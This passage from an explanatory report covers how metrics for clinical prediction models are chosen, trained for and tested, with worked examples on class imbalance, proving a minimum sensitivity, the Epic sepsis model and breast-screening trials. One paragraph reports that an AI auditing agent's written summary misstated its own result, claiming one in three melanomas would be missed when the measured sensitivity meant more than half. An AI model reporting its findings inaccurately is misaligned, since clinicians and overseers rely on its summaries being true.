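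Habits like these can carry over into reviews. Touhami, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, summarise 24 studies of tissue images by their accuracies, which range from 69% to nearly 100%. The studies used ten different datasets, so the range is little help in judging which model would miss fewer cancers. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a more worrying pattern, in which studies tend to report favourable metrics such as AUROC and omit calibration. This could be habit or selective reporting.

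None of this proves that researchers often believe metrics to be equivalent. The reviews counted the metrics that papers reported, but did not examine why researchers chose them. Someone who reports only AUROC may think it interchangeable with other metrics, or may know its limits and want a figure that readers can compare with earlier work. Most studies report several metrics, which is some evidence against the belief, though a paper can report five metrics without saying which one was used to choose between the models. Liu and colleagues warn that metrics "are not interchangeable summaries of predictive quality", but they do not measure how many people think otherwise. The most direct evidence is the remark by the manufacturer of the unplanned-care model that people often assume related metrics are similar, and that is one company's impression.

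The evidence that researchers seldom give a clinical reason for their metric is stronger, because the review of rare events and the earlier review of surgical AI both looked for a reason and mostly found none. But both covered research papers, and manufacturers may give better reasons in unpublished documents. It is also unclear how often the choice of metric changes which model a team selects. To find out, reviewers would need each study's error counts for every candidate model, including the rejected ones.

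## Training, setting the threshold and testing the requirement

The limit of four uncaught cases a year gives the invented service a minimum sensitivity of 98%, and its plausible harm ratios range from 50 to 150. Developers now have to build a model that reflects these choices, and then someone has to show that the model meets the requirement in patients whose data were not used to develop it.

### Building the trade-off into a model

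One way is to weight errors in the training loss. Ordinary log loss treats misses and false alarms alike. If developers multiply the loss for every patient with the disease by a weight w, the model learns to exaggerate risk. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, it will turn a true risk of p into:

predicted risk = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

Giving patients with the disease a weight of w during training multiplies the predicted odds of disease by w. With a weight of 49, a patient whose true risk is 2% gets a predicted risk of 50%, so flagging at 50% selects the same patients as flagging at 2% without weights. More generally, a weight of w with a threshold of 50% selects the same patients as an unweighted model with the threshold for a harm ratio of w. Developers who use the harm ratio as the weight therefore make the usual decision-analytic choice during training instead of afterwards.

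Many developers take the weight from the prevalence instead. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes models that warn of deterioration in hospital patients. The data had about 22 time windows without an event for every window with one, so the developers gave events a weight of about 22. If staff acted at a predicted risk of 50%, this weight would imply a harm ratio of 22, regardless of how much harm a missed deterioration does. The developers rejected oversampling because it distorts the base rate. But giving a case a weight of 22 has the same effect on log loss as including 22 copies of it, so weighting distorts the predicted risks just as much, and they need correcting either way.

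Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Random undersampling discards patients without the disease, and random oversampling duplicates patients who have it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new cases by choosing a point between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours among the other cases. Developers usually resample until both groups are the same size. With a year's data from the invented service, undersampling would discard 19,200 of the 19,600 patients without the disease, and oversampling would include each of the 400 cases 49 times. Either method inflates the predictions as a weight of 49 would:

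| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 30% | 95% |

If the hospital did not know this and flagged patients at a predicted risk of 10%, it would flag everyone with a true risk above 0.23%. It would be acting as if one missed case were as bad as 441 false alarms, rather than the nine it intended.

Developers can also maximise specificity subject to a minimum sensitivity. Sensitivity changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth approximation and add a penalty that grows while the model falls short of the minimum. Its final size shows how many more false alarms come with each extra case detected, which the team can compare with its harm ratio. The sepsis treatment studies used fixed penalties instead. A simpler method is to train several models normally, set each one's threshold to reach the minimum sensitivity on validation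 data, and keep the model with the highest specificity.

The last option is to train for accurate probabilities and adjust only the threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this approach. It shows that if the predicted risks are exactly right, no other rule using the same data can have higher specificity at the same sensitivity than a risk threshold. Real predictions are never exactly right, so weighting can sometimes help a model fit better near the threshold, as it may have done in the tamoxifen example. But adjusting only the threshold lets a second hospital with a different harm ratio use the same model and change one number.

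### Does correcting the imbalance help?

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared these options for logistic regression in 2022. They simulated 24 settings that varied the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000 patients), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and how common the event was (30%, 10% or 1%). In each setting they generated 2,000 training sets and trained models on the original data and on the data after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

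None of the corrections gave a higher median AUROC than the original data in any setting, and undersampling often gave a lower one. The corrections also badly damaged calibration, which the researchers measured with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to the predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. Without correction, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. With correction, it was at most −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7 when 1%, 10% and 30% of patients had the event. At the 1% event rate, this means the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high. These intercepts are close to the values the formula above gives for balanced data (−4.6, −2.2 and −0.8), so the damage is a direct consequence of the method.

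In their data on ovarian tumours, the corrected models had a sensitivity of about 70% at the default threshold of 50%, much the same as the uncorrected model after the change of threshold described earlier. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version. But the corrected models overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts of −1.3 to −1.5, so a surgeon who intended to refer women with a 30% risk of cancer would have referred many whose true risk was around 10%. At thresholds of 30% or more, the corrected models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than referring nobody.

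The distortion is predictable, so developers can partly reverse it. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on randomly resampled data. It generally restored calibration without changing AUROC, both in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial. But resampling is only worthwhile if the corrected model ranks patients better than a model trained without resampling.

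Logistic regression is a simple method, and other methods could give different results. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in simulations and found that some ranked patients better after correction. The table shows the median AUROC for four of them when 2% of patients had the event, as in the invented service. Each training set had about 1,800 patients, so only about 36 had the event.

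| Algorithm | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Undersampling improved the support vector machine a lot, but only enough to match logistic regression on the original data. Nearly all the models corrected for class imbalance overestimated risk. Recalibration corrected the average predicted risk but often left individual predictions too extreme. Random forests with oversampling stayed well calibrated in many of the simulations, but not when the researchers repeated the comparison with real intensive care records.

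*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of resampling on real patients, covering ten datasets, 605,842 people and eight types of model. Resampling typically lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01. It raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, but the Brier score for that task worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The original models for low blood sugar and cardiovascular death were also badly calibrated, so training on unaltered data does not guarantee accurate risks. The study tested only complete balancing, and milder resampling may do less damage.

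The direction of the error depends on which outcome is rare. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* found that a SMOTE-trained model underestimated stroke patients' risk of reaching hospital late, presumably because late arrival was the more common outcome. Without SMOTE, the logistic regression's Brier score improved from 0.180 to 0.122.

Two studies report more favourable results for resampling, but neither is strong evidence for it. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, predicted unplanned readmissions among 7,570 urology patients. The AUROC of their random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.96 with ADASYN, a method related to SMOTE. But they seem to have resampled the data before calculating such scores by cross-validation, in which a model is repeatedly trained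 on part of the data and tested on the rest. Synthetic cases made from the same patient could then appear in both parts. Undersampling, which creates no synthetic cases, raised the AUROC only to 0.83, which suggests that most of the gain with ADASYN was an artefact. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* reports that SMOTE raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, without severe miscalibration. That study also redefined the outcome, so it does not isolate the effect of SMOTE.

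For the invented service, the sensible default is to train on the original data, check calibration and adjust the threshold. The evidence on weighting the loss is weaker because none of the larger comparisons tested it. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* is a protocol for a planned review of both approaches, covering studies from 2009 to 2024.

### A score for uncertain prevalence

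Risks that are calibrated at one hospital can be wrong at another where the disease is more or less common. Flores and colleagues therefore propose choosing between models by their average performance over a plausible range of prevalences. Suppose the invented service has test data with a prevalence of 2%, but expects prevalences between 1% and 4% at the hospitals using the model. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that the harm ratio is 9. The calculation has five steps.

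1. Convert the harm ratio into a decision threshold, here 10%.
2. Set the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, from earlier data or by asking experts.
3. For each prevalence in the range, adjust every patient's predicted risk. This means multiplying the predicted odds by the odds of the new prevalence and dividing by the odds of the old one. A patient with a predicted risk of 8% at a prevalence of 2% has a risk of about 4% at a prevalence of 1%, and about 15% at a prevalence of 4%.
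4. Flag everyone whose adjusted risk reaches the threshold, reweight the patients to match the new prevalence, and calculate a version of net benefit. This version gives one point for each case found and, with a harm ratio of 9, one-ninth of a point for each healthy patient left alone.
5. Average the results, giving equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the prevalence. The half of the range from 1% to 2% then counts about as much as the half from 2% to 4%.

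A patient with a predicted risk of 8% crosses the threshold once the prevalence exceeds about 2.5%. If this patient has the disease, the model detects it only at prevalences in the top third of the range. The model still gets about half of the possible credit, because more patients have the disease at higher prevalences.

The average can be calculated without repeating these steps for hundreds of prevalences, because Flores and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a weighted log loss in which predictions outside a certain range are moved to its nearest edge. In this example the range runs from about 5% to 18%. The model would never flag a patient below 5% and would always flag one above 18%, so differences between predictions below 5%, or between predictions above 18%, do not affect the score. Ordinary log loss would penalise a model more for predicting 0.1% than 1% for a patient with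 the disease, although the model would miss the patient either way.

The method assumes that prevalence can change without changing the characteristics of patients with or without the disease. This assumption may fail if a new hospital sees more early cases, which are harder to detect. The harm ratio also has to be fixed, because averaging over uncertain harms as well makes the mathematics much harder. Flores and colleagues warn that the score can vary a lot between samples when errors have unequal costs. The score also does not show whether a model meets a minimum sensitivity, so the team should check that separately.

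### Matching metrics to an imaging task

Developers of imaging models also have to choose which task to test, because the same scan can be used to test whether a model detects a tumour, locates it or outlines its shape. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework for choosing metrics to suit the task. A consortium of 73 experts developed the framework through workshops and repeated surveys, and more than 75% had to agree on each part.

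The user first identifies the type of task. Image-level classification gives the whole image a label, object detection finds each lesion, semantic segmentation labels every pixel, and instance segmentation outlines each object separately. Treating detection as segmentation is a common mistake that can hide missed lesions, as in the earlier voxel example. The user then completes a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric, including how common each class is, whether some errors are worse than others, how small the structures are and how reliable the reference labels are. A decision tree uses the answers to recommend metrics.

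For a model that classifies whole images, the framework recommends expected cost when some confusions are more serious than others. For example, mistaking an advanced cancer for healthy tissue is worse than mistaking it for an early cancer. The framework also recommends metrics for each class, AUROC by default, and calibration metrics if users need reliable probabilities. For segmentation, it usually combines a measure of overlap with a measure of how closely the boundaries match. The boundary matters a great deal if radiotherapy depends on a tumour's outline, but a program that tracks cells may only need to find their centres.

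Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise choosing a test metric to suit the clinical task, not to match the training loss. The metric can then guide the choice of loss. They acknowledge that no method exists to show quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another, so their framework is based on expert consensus and worked examples. Users must still decide what value of each metric is good enough.

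### When developers push one number

A metric that a team reports alongside others can become misleading if the team optimises for it alone. Flagging everyone in the invented service would give a sensitivity of 100%, but the biopsies after 19,600 false alarms would seriously injure about 98 healthy people a year.

Teams can also raise the measured sensitivity by leaving patients out of the test. Suppose the software cannot read the scans of 20 of the 400 patients with the disease, and the developers exclude them. The model finds 373 of the other 380, a sensitivity of 98.2%. If the hospital sends patients with unreadable scans home, it finds only 373 of the 400, or 93%. A requirement should therefore specify what happens to patients with unreadable scans, and count them as missed unless they have another test.

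Even a proper score can fail to distinguish a useless model from a good one when the disease is rare. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% event rate, the best models had a Brier score of 0.02, as did a model that predicted zero risk for everyone.

### How many cases it takes to show 98%

Suppose a test includes 50 patients with the disease and the model finds all of them. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 95% would do this about 8% of the time. To show that sensitivity is at least 98% with 95% confidence, the test must be large enough that a model with a true sensitivity of 98% would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no misses, the number of cases n must satisfy:

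0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 149. Allowing some misses requires more cases, and the binomial distribution gives the numbers:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Chance that a model with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 7,450 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 11,800 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 15,650 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 19,300 | 46% |

These are averages, so a study of 7,450 patients would have about an even chance of including fewer than 149 cases. The last column shows that even a model that exceeds the requirement will often fail the smaller tests. A developer should therefore aim for a sensitivity well above 98%, or plan a larger study. If a model found 392 of 400 cases, which is exactly 98%, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is above about 96.4%.

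Everyone in the study also needs a reliable diagnosis, including the patients the model does not flag. Otherwise missed cases go undetected and sensitivity looks too high. If the only reliable test is the biopsy, performing it on 7,450 people would seriously injure about 37 of them, so the researchers would have to follow up unflagged patients in another way. They could instead collect 149 known cases from hospital records, which is much cheaper. But patients who already have a diagnosis may have more obvious disease than the patients the service will see, so the model may detect their disease more easily.

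#### Tuning the threshold on the test data

A team can always reach 98% sensitivity on a given set of cases by lowering the threshold until the model flags 98% of them. The result is weak evidence of the model's sensitivity in new patients, because the team chose the threshold to fit the original cases.

Suppose a team tunes the threshold on 50 cases and sets it as high as possible while still flagging 49. On new patients, the model would miss 3.9% of cases on average, almost twice the 2% that the team measured. There is a 74% chance that its true sensitivity is below the required 98%. If the team instead tuned the threshold to flag 98% of 400 cases, the model would miss about 2.2% of new cases on average, but the chance that its sensitivity is below the requirement would still be 59%.

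Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A model with a true sensitivity of 98% has about a 5% chance of finding all 149 cases. If a team tests ten such models on independent sets of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using the same cases each time makes the results more alike and lowers that chance, but the best model's result still overstates its true sensitivity. The team should choose the model and threshold on validation data, fix both, and then use a separate test set once. If the model fails and the team changes it, the next test needs new patients.

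### Patients hidden by the average

The earlier example of a rare variant shows why a test of overall sensitivity is not enough. If 40 of the 400 cases each year have the variant, the service would need data from about 74,500 patients, or nearly four years, to collect 149 cases of the variant. Even if the model found all 40 in one year, that would show with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity for the variant is at least about 93%. The manufacturer may have to collect cases from many hospitals, or tell users that it has not shown the model to be safe for this variant.

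Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of failure in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*. One of their examples was a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment for a large collapse, and 0.77 among those without one. The model was therefore worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients who had not yet been treated, who had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

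Averages can also hide differences between groups. Flores and colleagues examined a standard severity score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its predicted risks were almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients but badly miscalibrated for African American patients. Comparing AUROCs alone would suggest that the score served African American patients better, because its AUROC was higher for them. The public dataset had too few African American patients to show how general the problem is. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises manufacturers to set safety requirements for training data that address bias against particular groups, and warns them not to assume that a hospital's historical records are unbiased.

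Performance can also vary with how staff take an image. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built a program in which language models choose metrics using Metrics Reloaded and then test an imaging model under altered conditions. When they audited a melanoma classifier that performed at a prize-winning level, modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The program wrote in its summary that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas in ordinary clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. Such a tool can find weaknesses quickly, for less than 50 cents an audit, but a person should check its conclusions against the numbers.

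### Errors in the reference diagnosis

All these calculations depend on the reference diagnosis being correct. At low prevalence, even a small error rate in the reference can badly distort the estimated sensitivity. Suppose a study of 7,450 patients includes 149 with the disease, and the reference wrongly labels 1% of the others as having it, adding 73 false cases. A model that finds every real case and has a specificity of 96% would flag only about three of these 73. Its measured sensitivity would be 152 out of 222, or 68%.

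Reference errors can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the experts who label the scans overlook 20 of 400 cases because the tumours are faint, and the model misses the same 20. If it finds 376 of the 380 cases the experts recognised, its measured sensitivity is 99%, but its true sensitivity is 94%. The model is more likely to miss the same cases as the experts if it learned from labels by similar experts looking at the same type of scan. A better reference uses information the model does not have, such as biopsy results, a more detailed scan or later follow-up. If that is impossible, the team should at least have several experts label the scans independently, then calculate sensitivity twice, counting the disputed cases first as tumours and then as tumour-free.

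### A trial with the minimums fixed in advance

The best-known example of such a test is the trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It is autonomous, meaning that no clinician interprets the photographs first, so no one can immediately catch a case it misses. Patients with a negative result are told to return for another test in 12 months, which gives a second chance to find disease that has not progressed too far.

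Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American clinics. The software was meant to detect more than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina. For the reference diagnosis, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a separate type of retinal scan, and an independent reading centre graded them. The reference diagnosis was therefore based on more information than the software received.

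The researchers set the minimum sensitivity at 85% and the minimum specificity at 82.5% before the trial. They treated sensitivity as the main safety criterion because the software is meant to find people who need a specialist, while specificity limits needless referrals. They also measured how often the software could produce a result. Their reasons for choosing these measures don't explain why they allowed a miss rate of up to 15% rather than 10%. To derive that limit from the hazard, they would have needed to estimate how many missed patients would lose sight before their next test.

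| Measure | Minimum | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with a usable result | Not used here | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to obtain enough cases, and the published sensitivity and specificity are adjusted for this. Before adjustment, the software correctly flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. Based on these results, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had authorised in any field of medicine.

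Specificity was clearly above its minimum. Measured sensitivity was also above its minimum of 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The software missed 25 of the 198 cases, and it could have missed only about 20 for the test to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 85%. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a minimum applies to the measured value or to the lower confidence limit.

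*Diagnostic accuracy of a device for the automated detection of diabetic retinopathy in a primary care setting* (Verbraak, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of a European version on 1,425 people in Dutch primary care. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 79.4%, below the American minimum of 85%, though the confidence interval (66.5% to 87.9%) includes that minimum. The software detected every patient with sight-threatening retinopathy, but there were so few that the lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 77%.

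Another Dutch study shows how much measured sensitivity depends on the reference standard. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) used photographs from an existing screening programme. The software accepted the photographs of only 898 of 1,415 people (63%), far below the 96% in the American trial. Experts graded the same photographs by two established scales. The software found 91% of the 22 people who needed referral by one scale, and 68% of the 73 who needed it by the other.

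## What the metric becomes in clinical use

A hospital that installs a tested model usually has different patients from those in the test, and its staff change how they work once the model is running. Either difference can change how often the hospital misses cases or raises false alarms, even if the software stays the same.

### When the patients change

Suppose a second hospital adopts the invented service's original model, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. This hospital also assesses 20,000 patients a year, but only 0.5% of them have the disease.

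| One year, 20,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 100 |
| Cases found | 360 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 1,990 |
| PPV | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| Follow-up tests per case found | 6 | 23 |

The second hospital does nearly as many follow-up tests as the first but finds only 90 cases a year, compared with 360. If the test is the biopsy that seriously injures one patient in 200, each hospital seriously injures about ten people without the disease every year. At a harm ratio of 9, the model has a positive net benefit at the first hospital and a negative one at the second, which would do better to flag nobody. At a ratio of 50, the model is worth using at both hospitals.

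This calculation, like the score that Flores and colleagues proposed for uncertain prevalence, keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed because it assumes that hospitals differ only in the proportion of patients who have the disease. That assumption fails when the mix of mild and severe cases also differs. Suppose the model finds 95% of severe cases and 75% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 90% where three-quarters of cases are severe, but 80% where only a quarter are. Clinics that see people earlier tend to have lower prevalence and milder cases, so PPV and sensitivity can fall together. Specificity can also fall if more of the patients without the disease have a condition that resembles it.

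*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and found that its performance varied greatly with age. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 35% in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69, while specificity fell from 99% to 68%. A hospital with older patients would therefore measure a higher sensitivity and many more false alarms with the same software. PPV was highest in the youngest group, at 23% compared with 14% in the oldest, although sepsis was ten times rarer among the youngest patients. The youngest group had only 54 cases, but the result suggests that PPV should not be predicted from prevalence alone.

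A threshold chosen on stored cases may not transfer to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, followed by a live run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The scores shifted enough in the live run that the threshold needed resetting. The software did not influence care during that run, so the shift harmed nobody.

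### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a metric depends on when it is measured. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes during a patient's stay, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

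Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics and whom an alert could therefore have helped, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

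Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which define sepsis and its timing imprecisely. The definition of sepsis can change a model's AUROC considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for a single model under three different definitions. But Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65, although results varied widely between hospitals.

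#### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

An alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the model's performance at three points in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

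| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also preceded any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model and threshold are the same in every row. In the last row, the PPV was 5% and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a flagged patient was hardly more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient.

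Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data the model uses probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the score goes up. Researchers call this label leakage. It inflates every metric that counts predictions made after the order.

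Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Early predictions also use fewer test results, as Kamran and colleagues acknowledge, and a lactate test does not always mean that the doctor suspects sepsis. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found late warnings, with a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

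A minimum sensitivity for a warning model should therefore specify when a flag must appear to count, for instance before a clinician has ordered a test or treatment for the condition. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement with a model that only responds to tests or treatment the clinician has already ordered.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. Excluding predictions made after clinicians had acted lowered the range only to 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicions than the first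 did.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. PPV at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%.

The researchers' 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour with no blood count available, a situation in which the model is unreliable. At Michigan these were 30% of all patients with sepsis, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

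### Counting patients and counting alerts

The figures above count each hospital stay once, but staff can receive several alerts during one stay. Suppose a model flags ten patients, and two of them develop sepsis. Its PPV per patient is 20%. Now suppose each of the ten set off five alerts, and only one alert for each of the two sepsis patients came within a few hours of onset. Two of the 50 alerts were timely, so the PPV per alert is 4%.

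The second version of the Epic model shows a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if sepsis followed within four hours, while Tuttle and colleagues allowed eight hours.

| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| PPV, Wong and colleagues | 13% to 26% | 2% to 4% |
| AUROC, Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 |
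| PPV, Tuttle and colleagues | 14.5% | 4% |

In the Boston hospitals, that is the difference between six false alerts for every true one and 24.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay figures are also biased upwards. For patients with sepsis, these figures are based on the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they are based on the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay without sepsis lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues' own per-prediction figures may be too pessimistic, though, because they exclude the first two hours after admission, when the model raised many of its alerts. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in AUROC.

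The right count depends on what an alert does. A hospital needs the PPV per stay if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, and the PPV per alert if each alert interrupts a nurse. The hospital cannot estimate the workload from a supplier's PPV without knowing its unit and time limit.

### How alerts change what staff do

Staff who receive many false alerts may respond less to later ones (alert fatigue), so false positives can lead to missed cases. Suppose the invented service lowers its threshold, raising sensitivity from 90% to 93% and false alarms from 1,960 to 3,000. The model now flags 372 of the 400 cases, up from 360. But if the share of flags that staff act on falls from 95% to 90%, they follow up about 335 cases, down from 342.

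The harm of a false alarm includes any later case that someone misses because of it. A panel that counts only the unnecessary test will set the harm ratio too high and the threshold too low.

Many hospitals try to limit alert fatigue by muting alerts for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on their patients' records, and AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alerts early in their stay, and the mute then hides the alert that comes when sepsis is near. A nurse who dismisses a second alert because the first was wrong would produce the same result. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts but left PPV low.

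Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might reasonably balance alert fatigue against better decisions. None of the evaluations of the Epic model found a PPV close to that. But 60% would be a poor general target because it allows fewer than one false alarm per case found, and a service with a harm ratio of 50 should accept many more. The PPV can also be lower for a list that a nurse checks once a shift than for an alarm that interrupts a ward round.

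Patients react to false alarms too. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that women who have had a false-positive mammogram are less likely to attend later screening, although their long-term risk of breast cancer is higher than average. Other differences between the women may explain part of the association between false positives and lower attendance.

The opposite problem arises when the model does not flag a patient and the clinician becomes less vigilant. This is the automation bias that weakened the downstream check in the hazard analysis. Together with fatigue, it can leave a service worse off than it was without the model. Suppose clinicians working alone would find 320 of the invented service's 400 cases. The model correctly flags 360, a sensitivity of 90%, but clinicians act on only 80% of those flags, which gives 288 cases. Reassured by the absence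 of a flag, they catch only ten of the 40 cases the model misses. In total they find 298 cases, 22 fewer than they would alone.

A hospital can measure how a model's reassurance affects clinicians by asking them to read the same cases with and without the model. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used this design for mammograms, with six weeks between readings so that radiologists would not remember the images. Half of the examinations showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of the examinations are unlikely to become as complacent as those who see it in one of every few hundred, so studies with this many cancers may underestimate the effect. Measuring it under ordinary conditions requires a trial in routine care.

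### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two complete screening workflows between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores.

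Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
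| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
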